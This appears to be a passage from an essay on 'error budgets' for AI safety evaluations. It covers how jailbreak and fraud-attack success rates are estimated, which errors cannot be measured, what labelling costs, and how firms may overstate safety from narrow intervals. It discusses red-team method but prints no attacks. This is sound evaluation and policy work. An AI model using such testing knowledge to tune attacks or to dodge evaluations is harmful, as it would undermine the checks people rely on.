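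A harder objection to answer is that nobody can measure some of the largest errors. Messing acknowledges that his method can't be used to check whether a test's items cover what they are supposed to, and no formula gives the success rate of attacks that nobody has invented. The developer can still list such an error in the table with its direction and write "unknown" for its size.

An error budget can change how a developer spends its money. One extra attack raised the fraud estimate by 12 points, while 100 new requests in a second run would narrow the margin of error by only about 4 points. If the developer cares about attackers who can choose their method, it should try a third attack before adding requests. *Total survey error* recommends this kind of planning.

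Small teams can fairly object to the cost. The 400 labels in the example would cost $2,000 at $5 each, on top of the repeated runs. But a team starting from nothing could read all 100 responses for $500 and run the test in several batches with different seeds. It could report the counts, settings and attacks at almost no cost. Messing also found that a small pilot and a run eight times larger gave broadly the same guidance on where to spend money. The expense is harder to avoid when the labels require scarce experts or the attack needs a long search for every seed.

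The most serious risk is that a company will present an error budget as proof that its model is safe. A narrow interval around a low rate looks reassuring, and readers may skip the list of what it leaves out. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a low score from one grader does not guarantee that a model is safe. Kaur argues mathematically that a test with no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate only for requests like those in the test. Without evidence linking those requests to real use, the test puts no upper limit on the rate elsewhere, because all the failures could lie among requests that it almost never includes.

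A regulator could reduce this risk by requiring developers to state, in the same sentence as the jailbreak rate, any errors that bias it in only one direction. The regulator could also accept the result only for the model version, attacks and number of attempts that the developer tested.
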